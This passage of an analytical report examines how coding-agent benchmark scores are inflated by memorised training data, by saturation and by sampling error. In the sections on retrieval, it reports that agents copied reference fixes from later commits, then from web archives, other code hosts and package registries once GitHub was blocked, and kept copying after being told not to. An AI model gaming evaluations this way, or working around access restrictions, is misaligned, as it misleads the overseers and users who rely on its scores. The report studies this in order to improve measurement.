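
On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's procedure found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete reference patch.

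### A parameter remembered from the release notes

GPT-5.2's attempt at django-14725 is clearer evidence that memory can affect a score. The hidden tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the task description does not ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter with this name "around 4.1 or 4.2" and decided to implement it because hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The parameter did first appear in Django 4.1, and OpenAI attributes the model's knowledge of it to the release notes.

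GPT-5.2 needed only ordinary documentation published after the fix to do this, not the benchmark or the patch. A model that programmed just as well but had not been exposed to that documentation would probably have failed.

The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI considered them almost impossible. OpenAI published the model's reasoning for only this one, so it is unclear how many of the others the model solved from memory.

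### From recall to an inflated score

OpenAI concludes that improvements on Verified increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The training data contained solutions to many of the tasks.
2. The model can use them while it works as an agent, when nobody is prompting it to remember.
3. Without them, it would have failed some of the tasks that it passed.
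4. There are enough of these tasks to change its score noticeably.

Good evidence suggests that training data contained many solutions. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) studied six bug-fixing benchmarks, including Verified. More than 85% of the benchmarks' source projects appear in The Stack v2, a large public collection of training code. More than half of the fixes were still in those projects' code, so a recent copy would include them.

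An agent may fail to use knowledge that its model can recall when questioned. GPT-5.2 did use what it knew about `edit_only`, but Wu and colleagues also examined 30 tasks that leading agents kept failing even though the models had probably seen the fixes. In 16 of them, the agents had looked for the fault in the wrong place, so knowing the fix would have been of little use.

Controlled experiments confirm that training on test questions can raise scores. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compared models trained with and without test questions. The gap in their scores shrank as training on other material continued, then widened again after post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model particular tasks. After that stage, the gap exceeded 2 points in all but one case. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025),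 training a small model on three copies of six maths and science benchmarks raised its average score from 42.5% to 53.3%. These experiments deliberately exposed fairly small models to test questions, so the effect may be very different in size for a large coding model.

It is much harder to establish that a model would have failed without its memory. The username task shows why, since the bug report already contains a working fix. Let $e$ be the share of tasks whose solutions the model saw, $p_1$ its success rate on those tasks, and $p_0$ the success rate it would have had on the same tasks without seeing the solutions. Then

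$$\text{inflation} = e\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

If a model saw the solutions to 80% of the tasks, passed 85% of those tasks and would have passed 80% of them anyway, its overall score is only 4 points too high. Recall studies give evidence about $e$, but estimating $p_0$ requires a comparison with tasks the model has not seen.

### Estimates of the effect of training

Wu and colleagues estimated the effect of contamination by removing the tasks that each model had probably seen. They first asked the model to complete rare snippets of a project's code, to test whether the project was in the model's training data. They then checked whether the fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. On three models with public training data, this method distinguished seen from unseen tasks fairly well.

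The remaining tasks are harder on average. Reviewers expected about 15% of them to take an engineer more than an hour, compared with 9% of the full benchmark. The last column of the table therefore reweights the results to match the full benchmark's mix of time estimates:

| Model and release date | All 500 tasks | Probably unseen tasks | Unseen tasks, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
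| Claude 3.5, June 2024 | 62.8% | 51.8% | 55.2% |
| Claude 4, May 2025 | 76.8% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| Doubao-Seed, May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |

Wu and colleagues report the drop as a share of the original score. This share is 42.5% for GPT-4 and 5.2% for Doubao-Seed, which they take as a sign that newer models generalise better. In reweighted percentage points, the drop is 7.4 for GPT-4 and between 1.2 and 4.1 for the three models from 2025. Each model had only 149 to 174 unseen tasks, so the drops for the 2025 models could be due to chance.

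These estimates could be too low or too high. A task often counts as unseen because someone later rewrote or removed the fix, but the model may have read the fix in an older copy of the project, which would hide part of the effect. Code that programmers keep rewriting may also be difficult in ways that the time estimates miss, which would exaggerate the effect.

Chen and colleagues kept the tasks the same but disguised the repositories. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near each fault without changing what it did. A Django class called `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. With all the changes in place, the scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. They also tested each change alone on three of the models. Renaming lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2. The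 models evidently relied more on familiar names in the code than on familiar wording in the issues.

To check whether the new names themselves make tasks harder, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model resolved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise, so they conclude that the changes do not make a task harder.

But 17.3% is only 19 tasks. On Verified, the disguise had reduced the same model's successes by about a quarter. A similar loss here would be fewer than five tasks, which chance could easily have hidden. Less apt names would also slow down a human programmer. On one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones before submitting the same fix.

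Even if the disguise is fair, it mainly removes the agent's familiarity with the repository. That familiarity will help someone who wants an agent to work on Django, but not a company with private code.

GPT-5.4-mini resolved 46.8% of Verified but only 17.3% of the 110 newer tasks, a gap of about 30 points. Disguising Verified's repositories lowered the model's score by 11 points. The rest of the gap could come from the newer tasks being harder, or from the model still recalling Verified's tasks after the renaming.

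*FIRE-Bench* (2026) used 40 tasks in which agents try to rediscover published research findings, and compared older and newer tasks at each level of difficulty. GPT-5 scored 61.8 on easy tasks from before its training cutoff and 61.6 on easy tasks from after it. It did better on the older medium tasks but worse on the older hard ones, so it had no consistent advantage on older tasks. But each group had so few tasks that only a large effect would have been visible.

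For models from 2025, training exposure probably added a few points at most to scores on Verified. No study of this kind covers the models that now score above 95%, but their scores are suspicious because they require passing many tasks that OpenAI's audit found extremely difficult or impossible to pass. The audit found 82 such tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, failing about 15 tasks in total, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Some of the required names and behaviours may have been easier to guess than the reviewers thought, but it seems unlikely that an agent could guess so many, so memory or retrieval probably explains part of the result.

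### How agents find existing fixes

Answers that an agent finds during a run are easier to study than answers it learned in training, because evaluators can read the record of its actions and block the sources it used.

Poolside, a company that trains coding models, came across the problem when its Laguna M.1 model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped 20% over a weekend of training, to about 64%. That score would have led the leaderboard, but the model had not made a similar jump on other benchmarks. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes what the company found.

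A task's repository may still contain commits made after the task's starting point, including the fix itself. Poolside's model Laguna M.1 had learned to search these commits. After Poolside deleted them, agents looked for the project on GitHub. When Poolside blocked GitHub, the agents tried web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries, which distribute finished versions of software, though not always successfully.

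The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that all four agent benchmarks it used let agents retrieve solutions in some way. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reported that the software that prepared SWE-bench Multilingual's tasks had deleted later commits only from Python projects. After the researchers deleted them from the other projects too, none of eight models scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest drop, 8.0 points.

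Small details can also help an agent find the fix. In *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of faults in distributed software, folder names contained the original issue number, which agents used as a search term. After the researchers renamed the folders and removed the later commits, the share of GPT-5.4's attempts that they flagged for retrieving the fix fell from 28.3% to 1.1%.

### How much retrieval adds

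Cursor measured how often agents retrieved fixes and how much their scores depended on doing so. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that an auditing agent read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro without knowing which had passed. It judged that Claude had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs. Claude found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the repository's history in 9%.

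Cursor then repeated the tests with the repository's history removed and internet access limited to package registries:

| Model | Benchmark | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's model) | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
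| GPT-5.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on SWE-Bench Pro as well.

Opus 4.8 could probably solve by itself about three quarters of the tasks on which it had looked up the answer. Runs with a retrieved fix were 63% of its successes, or about 55 points of its 87.1% score. If it had been unable to solve any of those tasks alone, its score would have fallen to about 32% when access was restricted, but it fell only to 73.0%.

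While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. After they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of them. The other 114 are worth 15.6 points on the 731-task benchmark, close to the 14.1 points that Opus 4.8 lost.

The loss was larger in SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark. Dan and colleagues report that its makers blocked code-hosting sites and hid test files, and that 186 of one model's passes became failures while 15 failures became passes. If the comparison covered all 731 tasks, the net loss was 23 percentage points.

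Cursor's estimates are uncertain. Restricting internet access also removes documentation that agents could use legitimately, which may account for part of the drop. But the restricted setup still allowed package registries, where Poolside had seen agents look for solutions, so some retrieval of solutions may have continued. Jain also uses the results to argue for benchmarks based on private code, such as Cursor's own, though the company did publish the unflattering result that its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

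The amount of retrieval also depends on the setup. When Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues removed only the later commits from SWE-Bench Pro in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), Opus 4.6 lost 6.9 points. In Cursor's tests, the same model lost almost nothing even without web access. The prompts may explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues encourage Claude models to aim for many tool calls, and an agent making extra calls may end up reading the project's history. Jain also saw more retrieval attempts when the model was instructed to work without stopping.

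Jain concludes that retrieval is far more common in newer models, except for OpenAI's. This pattern holds for the models in Cursor's tests, but not everywhere. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on most tasks when run at extra high effort. When Dan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 internet access on the repaired benchmark, only 5% of its runs contacted a code-hosting site. The tasks, prompts and harnesses differed, so these rates can't be used to rank the models' honesty.

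Restricting what an agent can access during a run does not prevent it from recalling solutions it saw in training. Dan and colleagues point out that the public fixes in SWE-Bench Pro are older than the models they tested. Opus 4.8's score of 73.0% may therefore still include tasks it solved by recalling those fixes.

### Looking things up as normal engineering

Programmers routinely search the web and a project's history, so it may seem unfair to penalise an agent for doing the same. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case in which the bug description suggested that an earlier fix had stopped working. The agent searched the history for that fix, found a commit containing the answer and copied it almost line for line. The researchers blame the benchmark for including that history.

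Blocking every source also has drawbacks. Some issues link to pages or images that explain the problem. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) acknowledges this but still blocks web access because it treats leaked answers as the greater danger. It also forbids agents to inspect the project's history. Where it cannot enforce this, it counts a successful run as a failure if the agent inspected the history. This rule penalises an agent that reads old commits to find out when a bug appeared, which is ordinary debugging.

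*FrogNano* (2026) makes a more useful distinction based on dates. An agent may read commits from before the task's starting point, even if the old code resembles the fix. Reading a later commit about the same issue and using it in the submission counts as a leak. A programmer fixing an open bug has the earlier commits but not the later fix, because nobody has written it yet, so skill at finding that fix is of no use on a new problem.

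Dates don't always show whether an agent's result is contaminated. Adams and colleagues describe an agent that had to recreate an image-rendering program and found a similar program on its author's website. They are right not to treat this as plain cheating, because the program was not the solution and adapting known solutions to related problems is a valuable skill.

It is also hard to blame an agent for breaking a rule nobody gave it. When Adams and colleagues added an instruction not to copy solutions from the internet or the project's history, a model that had often copied them did so less, but did not stop. NIST, the US standards agency, treats blame and measurement as separate questions. If agents can pass a benchmark by an unintended route, it does not measure what its designers intended, whatever the agents understood.

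Retrieval also makes comparisons unfair to models that do not use it. Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points on SWE-bench Multilingual with open access, but trailed it by 4.5 with restricted access. The restricted scores are a better guide for a company choosing between the two to fix bugs that nobody has solved yet.

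## Saturation: when scores stop separating agents

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the strongest agents. The usual sign is a plateau, where new models keep arriving but the best score hardly moves. The remedy depends on the cause. If agents have mastered nearly all the tasks, the benchmark needs harder ones. If most of the tasks they still fail are flawed, those tasks need repair. If the agents differ by less than the sampling error, the part of a score that depends on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain, the benchmark needs more tasks. A plateau can also mean that models have stopped improving, in which case the benchmark is working.

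### Three years of scores

In 2023, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench. SWE-bench Verified started at 33.2% in August 2024 with GPT-4o. These are some of the best scores since then:

| Date | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 74.9% | not yet released |
| September 2025 | | 23.3% |
| February 2026 | 80.9% | |
| April 2026 | 93.9% | 77.8% |
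| June 2026 | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| By September 2026 | 97.0% | 81.2% |

These scores come from different harnesses and settings, and many come from the companies that built the models. SWE-bench has its own leaderboard, but Willison (2026) points out in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that it is rarely updated.

Scores on Verified seemed to have plateaued by February 2026, after rising only six points in six months. OpenAI audited the dataset and attributed the remaining failures mostly to it rather than to the models. On 23 February, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended that other developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. The plateau was not a hard limit, since in April Anthropic reported 93.9% on Verified in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report it published with the model).

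Pro lasted an even shorter time. The Center for AI Safety had moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro because leading models were approaching Verified's ceiling. But the best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro after five months.

Not all other companies have followed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 leaves out Verified but still reports 81.2% on Pro. Anthropic released a successor on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so that may no longer be the highest score.

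### How much of a score is luck

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks that its makers could have chosen, and a different selection would give a somewhat different score. If an agent resolves a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, with one run per task, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 80% on Verified's 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points. A score of 70% on 113 tasks, the size of DeepSWE, has a standard error of 4.3 points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5% for the Verified score and from about 62% to 78% for the DeepSWE score. When two agents attempt separate sets of tasks, both scores contribute error. With 113 tasks each and scores near 70%, the gap between the agents has to reach about 12 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance.

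Sampling error can hide differences between agents at any score. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports scores of 41.5%, 41.3% and 40.8% for three models, each with a margin of error of more than six points. Those margins are too wide to rank the three models, even though all of them fail most of the tasks. The same benchmark easily separates Fable 5, at 65.5%, from Claude Opus 4.8, at 45.3%.

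Published margins of error often leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on each of them 15 times. The model scored 55.8%, with a stated standard error of between 1.6 and 2 points. The formula gives 1.6 points for 990 separate tasks and 6.1 for 66, so Anthropic appears to have counted each run as a separate task. As with Real-SWE, the true standard error lies between these figures, 1.6 and 6.1 points.

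The DeepSWE leaderboard's interval likewise covers run-to-run variation, according to Epoch AI. Such an interval shows how much a score might change if someone repeated the test on the same tasks, but not whether one agent would still lead on other tasks of the same kind.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Two agents usually attempt the same tasks, which makes a more precise comparison possible. Tasks that both resolve, or both fail, say nothing about which agent is better. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only the first agent resolves and $c$ the number that only the second resolves. The gap between their scores is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

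$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose two agents score 83% and 80% on the same 500 tasks. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the 3-point gap has a standard error of 2.5 points, so it is weak evidence of a difference. But if the agents disagree on only 35 tasks, of which the first resolves 25 and the second 10, comparing them task by task gives a standard error of 1.2 points. If the agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

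The advantage shrinks as the agents disagree more often. If they split 115 tasks by 65 to 50, the gap is still 3 points, but the standard error is 2.1 and a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. Some of these disagreements are variation between runs, like the changes Liu and Han saw when they reran the same setup. Running each agent several times and comparing their average success on each task reduces this noise.

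A paired comparison requires each agent's result on every task, so readers cannot make one from the totals in a launch announcement.

### Why tasks near 50% success separate agents best

An improved agent gains most on tasks that it previously resolved about half the time. Suppose an update doubles an agent's odds of success on every task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

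| Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Chance variation also shrinks towards the ends of the scale, but more slowly than the gain does. For a small improvement in the odds, the gain on a task is proportional to $p(1-p)$, while the standard deviation of one result is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The number of tasks needed to detect the improvement is therefore proportional to

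$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p(1-p)}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

By this measure, 100 tasks with a 50% success rate are as informative as 526 tasks with a 95% success rate. Verified's 500 tasks are now roughly as informative about the best agents as 100 well-chosen tasks would be, even if every Verified task is sound.

An overall score near 50% can come from tasks that agents resolve almost always or almost never. If every agent always resolved the same half of the tasks and never resolved the other half, they would all score 50% and the benchmark could not separate them. Anthropic found something close to this on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks from scientific research. A given model resolved two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. A flawed task that no agent can pass doesn't help separate agents either, because they all fail it.

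The same system card shows how little SWE-Bench Pro now reveals about the top models:

| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 81.2% | 79.2% | 80% | 64.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 55.8% | 52.3% | 42.0% | 37.3% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 57% | 52% | 48% | 32% |

The three Claude models are clearly not interchangeable, although they score within two points of each other on Pro. They are almost 14 points apart on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and nine apart on FrontierSWE v2. These two benchmarks test different kinds of work and have few tasks, so the larger gaps may not carry over to ordinary software projects. But each Terminal-Bench task was run 15 times, so Fable 5.1's lead over Fable 5 on those 66 tasks is not run-to-run noise.

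### How agents passed tasks that seemed impossible

OpenAI found flaws in 82 of the 500 tasks in Verified. If agents could not pass any of those tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, averaged over five runs. It failed about 30 tasks per run, so even if all of those were flawed, it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 in an average run.

One commenter in Hacker News' *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, a discussion of OpenAI's announcement, concluded that the supposedly incorrect problems must be solvable after all. That is true in the sense that agents can pass them, but it leaves open how. Let $s$ be an agent's success rate on the sound tasks and $g$ its success rate on the flawed ones. Then

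$$0.836\,s + 0.164\,g = 0.939$$

Mythos Preview passed 63% of the flawed tasks if it passed every sound one, and 78% if it passed 97% of the sound ones.

**The audit may have counted too many tasks.** OpenAI's reviewers looked for tests that could reject correct solutions, but such tests may still accept some of them. Even o3 may have occasionally solved some of the 82 tasks. The 83.6% is therefore the expected score of an agent that never happens to satisfy an unstated requirement, not a strict maximum. But for miscounting to be the whole explanation, the reviewers would have to be wrong about at least 51 of the 82 tasks, which is unlikely given how many engineers checked each one.

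The agent may have guessed the missing details. OpenAI concedes that some models might think to create a function called `get_annotation` for the Pylint task. The name is natural and resembles `get_visibility`, which the test file imports on the same line. A thorough agent might also fix related faults that the description never mentioned, as the tests for the SymPy task require. But doing more than the description asks can also cause failures. On DeepSWE, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes failed hidden tests because it added input checks or followed the project's conventions more closely than the reference solution did.

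An agent may have remembered requirements that the task didn't state. GPT-5.2's recall of the `edit_only` parameter shows that this is possible. Anthropic tried to measure the effect of memorisation for Mythos Preview. A Claude model compared every patch with the reference patch and estimated the probability that the agent had memorised the solution. It looked for signs such as distinctive comments, or identical code where other approaches were possible. A simpler program also searched for copied comments. Anthropic counted a task as possibly memorised if either method flagged any attempt by any model.

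At Anthropic's main threshold, this removed 8 to 15% of the tasks in Verified, Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 was originally 13.1 points on Verified, and it shrank by at most 3.5 points on any of the three benchmarks. Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement, and the result is good evidence that most of the lead is real.

Anthropic's filtering analysis is much weaker evidence about the flawed tasks. Removing 8 to 15% of Verified takes out 40 to 75 tasks, which could include most of the flawed tasks that Mythos Preview must have passed. The filter could also miss the memorisation that matters here, because a model that remembers one parameter name copies little text. As Anthropic loosened the filter and suspect tasks returned, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic acknowledges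 that this is consistent with the model having memorised some of the harder tasks.

At least 75 of the 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified have tests that demand too much, so overly weak tests are a poor explanation for why its scores no longer separate agents.

Guessing and memory are therefore the most likely explanations for Verified. To distinguish between them, researchers could take a task whose tests require an unstated name and make several versions, each using a different but equally natural name in both the reference patch and the tests. An agent that guesses should pass several versions some of the time, while one that remembers should pass mainly the original.

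Weak tests matter more on SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of its 731 tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, the ceiling would seem to be 70%. At 80.3%, an agent fails about 144 tasks, so it must pass at least 75 of the roughly 219 broken ones. But OpenAI's count of broken tasks includes those with low-coverage tests, which an agent can pass without finishing the work. These don't lower the ceiling:

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers' review |
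|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Tasks with mainly low-coverage tests | 30 | 69 |
| Other broken tasks | 170 | 180 |
| Ceiling without the other broken tasks | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Other broken tasks passed at 80.3% | at least 26 | at least 36 |

The number of surprising passes falls from 75 to between 26 and 36. An agent that passed all other tasks would need to pass only 15 to 20% of the tasks with strict tests or poor descriptions. A few good guesses, some memory of public fixes and a modest overcount could easily explain that pass rate.

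Answer retrieval can also push a score above the ceiling, as it did for Opus 4.8 in Cursor's tests. It probably contributed less to the 80.3% that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5. In the same system card, Opus 4.8 scores 69.2%, below even the 73.0% it scored in Cursor's tests with restricted access. Anthropic's setup therefore probably did not allow much successful retrieval, though the comparison is rough because the harnesses differed.

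Agents score 84% to 98% on Dan and colleagues' repaired version of Pro, which suggests that flawed tasks caused many of the remaining failures. Part of the increase may come from clearer descriptions or from dropping difficult tasks. But if most of Pro's sound tasks had still been too hard, repairing the flawed ones would not have produced scores that high. Scores on Pro probably plateau near 80% because agents have mastered many of its tasks and many of the others are flawed.

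### What a saturated benchmark can still measure

In the Hacker News discussion of OpenAI's announcement, Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, agreed that Verified was saturated at 93.9% but argued that any model below that score still had room to improve. He added that all benchmarks eventually saturate, but that SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Multimodal, which adds images such as screenshots to the issues, had not yet saturated.

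Press is right that saturation depends on which agents take the test. If one small model scores 60% on Verified and another scores 80%, the gap is about seven standard errors, even without pairing their results by task. The same pattern appears in the Rails programming benchmark results that Ruby on Rails (2026) published in September. The top four of 17 models scored 92%, 92%, 90% and 90%, while the others scored between 65% and 84%. The scores give little indication of which of the top four is best, but they can help someone choose a cheaper model.

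Once several agents can complete nearly all of a benchmark's tasks, cost may be the most useful result. On the Rails benchmark, Fable 5.1 cost about half as much to run as Fable 5 and about 40% less than Opus 5.

Even if Press is right, Verified still has other problems. Strict tests can reject a weak model's correct work, and a new small model may have seen the same published solutions as a large one. A model that scores 75% today may be less capable than one that scored 75% in 2025 if it had more opportunity to learn the answers. Verified is therefore more useful for comparing weaker models trained at about the same time than for tracking progress over the years.

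Scores have since risen clearly on only one of his two examples of unsaturated benchmarks. The best score on Multilingual was 87.3% when he wrote in late April, and Mythos 5 reached 92.2% in June. On Multimodal, Mythos Preview scored 59.0% in April, Mythos 5 scored 54.9% in June, and the later Opus 5 scored 59.4%. Agents still have much room to improve on Multimodal, and chance is unlikely to have hidden a large improvement. Either the tasks require a skill that newer models have not gained, or many of them are flawed. Someone would have to inspect the failures to find out which.

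### What saturation costs safety frameworks and forecasts

OpenAI says that tracking and forecasting coding ability is an important part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model's capabilities require stronger safeguards. The Center for AI Safety moved its dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro partly to give its discussions of AI safety a firmer basis. Saturation harms these uses more than it harms product comparisons.

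A low score on sound tasks can support an argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If an agent resolves only 20% of a set of day-long engineering tasks, it probably cannot run a large software project alone. A score of 97% only sets a minimum for what the agent can do, so it cannot rule the capability out. High scores on SWE-bench Verified are especially uninformative because so few of its tasks are long. An agent that resolves nearly all the benchmark's tasks could be just short of a policy's capability threshold or far beyond it.

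Grading errors can mislead a safety team in either direction. Tests that reject correct work make a model look less capable and could delay needed safeguards. Memorised answers and weak tests make it look more capable, which could divert attention to the wrong model or risk. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can distort research priorities and misrepresent safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. A policy threshold tied to a Pro score could also have become meaningless within months of being adopted.

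Forecasters face a further difficulty, because equal gains in points do not represent equal progress. Verified rose by about one point a month in the six months to February 2026. A straight line through those scores would have predicted about 83% in April, not 93.9%. Forecasters often use an S-shaped curve instead, which flattens as scores approach the ceiling $C$. A score $S$ then corresponds to a position on the curve of

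$$L = \ln\frac{S}{C-S}$$

and steady progress means that $L$ rises by the same amount each month.

With $C = 100\%$, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% increased $L$ by 0.35 in six months. The jump from 80.9% to 93.9% increased it by 1.29, equivalent to about 22 months at the earlier pace. But because of the flawed tasks, a forecaster in April could not have known the ceiling. With $C = 95\%$, the same jump is equivalent to about 38 months. A score of 97.0% after April made a 95% ceiling implausible.

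The choice of benchmark also affects the estimate. *How good is Mythos?* compares Mythos Preview with the trend in earlier models and finds it about three months ahead on SWE-Bench Pro, but only a month or two ahead on average across many high-quality benchmarks. The paper notes considerable uncertainty in the Pro figure and raises memorisation as a concern. A forecast based on Pro alone would have predicted faster progress than one based on the wider set, and it would not have been possible to tell from the scores how much of the difference came from coding ability.

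## Building replacement benchmarks

The public tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro come from old code changes, so agents can remember or look up the solutions, and many of the tests fit only one programmer's code. Benchmark designers have tried four main alternatives:

| Remedy | Fault it corrects | Fault it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly written tasks (DeepSWE) | Public solutions, tests copied from one pull request | Contamination can return once the tasks are public | Expert time |
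| Continually refreshed tasks (SWE-rebench, SWE-bench-Live) | Training contamination | Unfair tests, scores from different months | Collecting tasks and rerunning agents |
| Private tasks (CursorBench) | Public solutions | Outsiders cannot check the tasks or scores | Access to private code |
| Contests (CodeClash, AlgoTune) | A fixed maximum score | A narrow range of work | Computing time |

### DeepSWE: tasks written from scratch

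Datacurve released DeepSWE on 26 May 2026. Programmers wrote its 113 tasks from scratch for 91 open-source projects in TypeScript, JavaScript, Python, Rust and Go. Epoch AI notes that the solutions were never submitted to the projects, so at launch models could not have memorised them and agents could not find them.

In *DeepSWE*, a conference talk for Datacurve, Shi (2026) says the benchmark's tasks come from programmers who set challenges and compete with each other on the company's platform. Many maintain or regularly contribute to the projects they write tasks for, so they can judge whether a change is realistic. Each project must have more than 500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and be in active development. The typical project supplies a single task, so no project can dominate the score.

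According to Datacurve, the reference solutions average 668 lines, more than five times as many as on SWE-Bench Pro. The instructions average 2,158 characters, about half the length of Pro's. *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, a third-party guide to the tasks, counts 5,133 hidden tests, with a median of 38 per task.

The tests check only what a program does, so an agent can pass them with any arrangement of helper functions. Shi's example is a request to support two kinds of hook, a piece of code that a user attaches to a program. A synchronous hook finishes before the program moves on, while an asynchronous one may finish later. One test could attach a synchronous hook and check that it ran. Another could attach a hook that waits ten milliseconds and check that the program waits for it.

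Such tests can also catch incomplete work. Shi reports that Claude models often implemented the synchronous half of a request like this one but not the asynchronous half, and that about two-thirds of the Claude runs examined left out part of a request. The runs examined were probably failed ones, since Claude Opus 4.7 passed 54% of its attempts.

A test still has to call the new feature by name, and the agent must learn that name from the instructions or the surrounding code. Shi concedes that the instructions sometimes steer agents towards a particular method. Even so, TestJack found some of the descriptions underspecified, so hand-written tests do not eliminate unstated requirements.

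### DeepSWE's scores at launch and six months later

The launch page, *DeepSWE*, reported scores of 70% for GPT-5.5, 56% for GPT-5.4, 54% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chance would not easily explain GPT-5.5's 16-point lead over Opus 4.7 on 113 tasks, but the two-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 means little. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, soon replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index.

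These are some of the best scores that LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* listed in November, all on the revised version of the benchmark that Datacurve released in June:

| Model | Score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | 79.0% | Meta |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77.9% | Google DeepMind |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 75.5% | Moonshot |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.3% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | Datacurve |
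| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8% | Datacurve |

The ten best entries scored between 73.7% and 79.0%. If the first and tenth had attempted separate sets of 113 tasks, the 5.3-point gap between them would have a standard error of 5.6 points. The harnesses also differ, since Moonshot used Claude Code and Datacurve uses mini-SWE-agent. DeepSWE's total scores therefore no longer show which leading agent is best, although they still separate the leading agents from weaker ones.

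A task-by-task comparison would be more precise. Readers can make one for the agents on Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page, which has 36,289 results on individual tasks from 68 configurations.

### Criticism and corrections

A few days after the launch, *Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026) tested whether each reference solution passed its own hidden tests. All 113 failed on the first run because Kim's machine lacked a piece of software. After Kim fixed that, 109 passed and four failed, and the four failed again when run alone. Kim could not tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests unreliable or the environment out of date. If no correct solution can pass those four tasks, the highest possible score is 96.5%.

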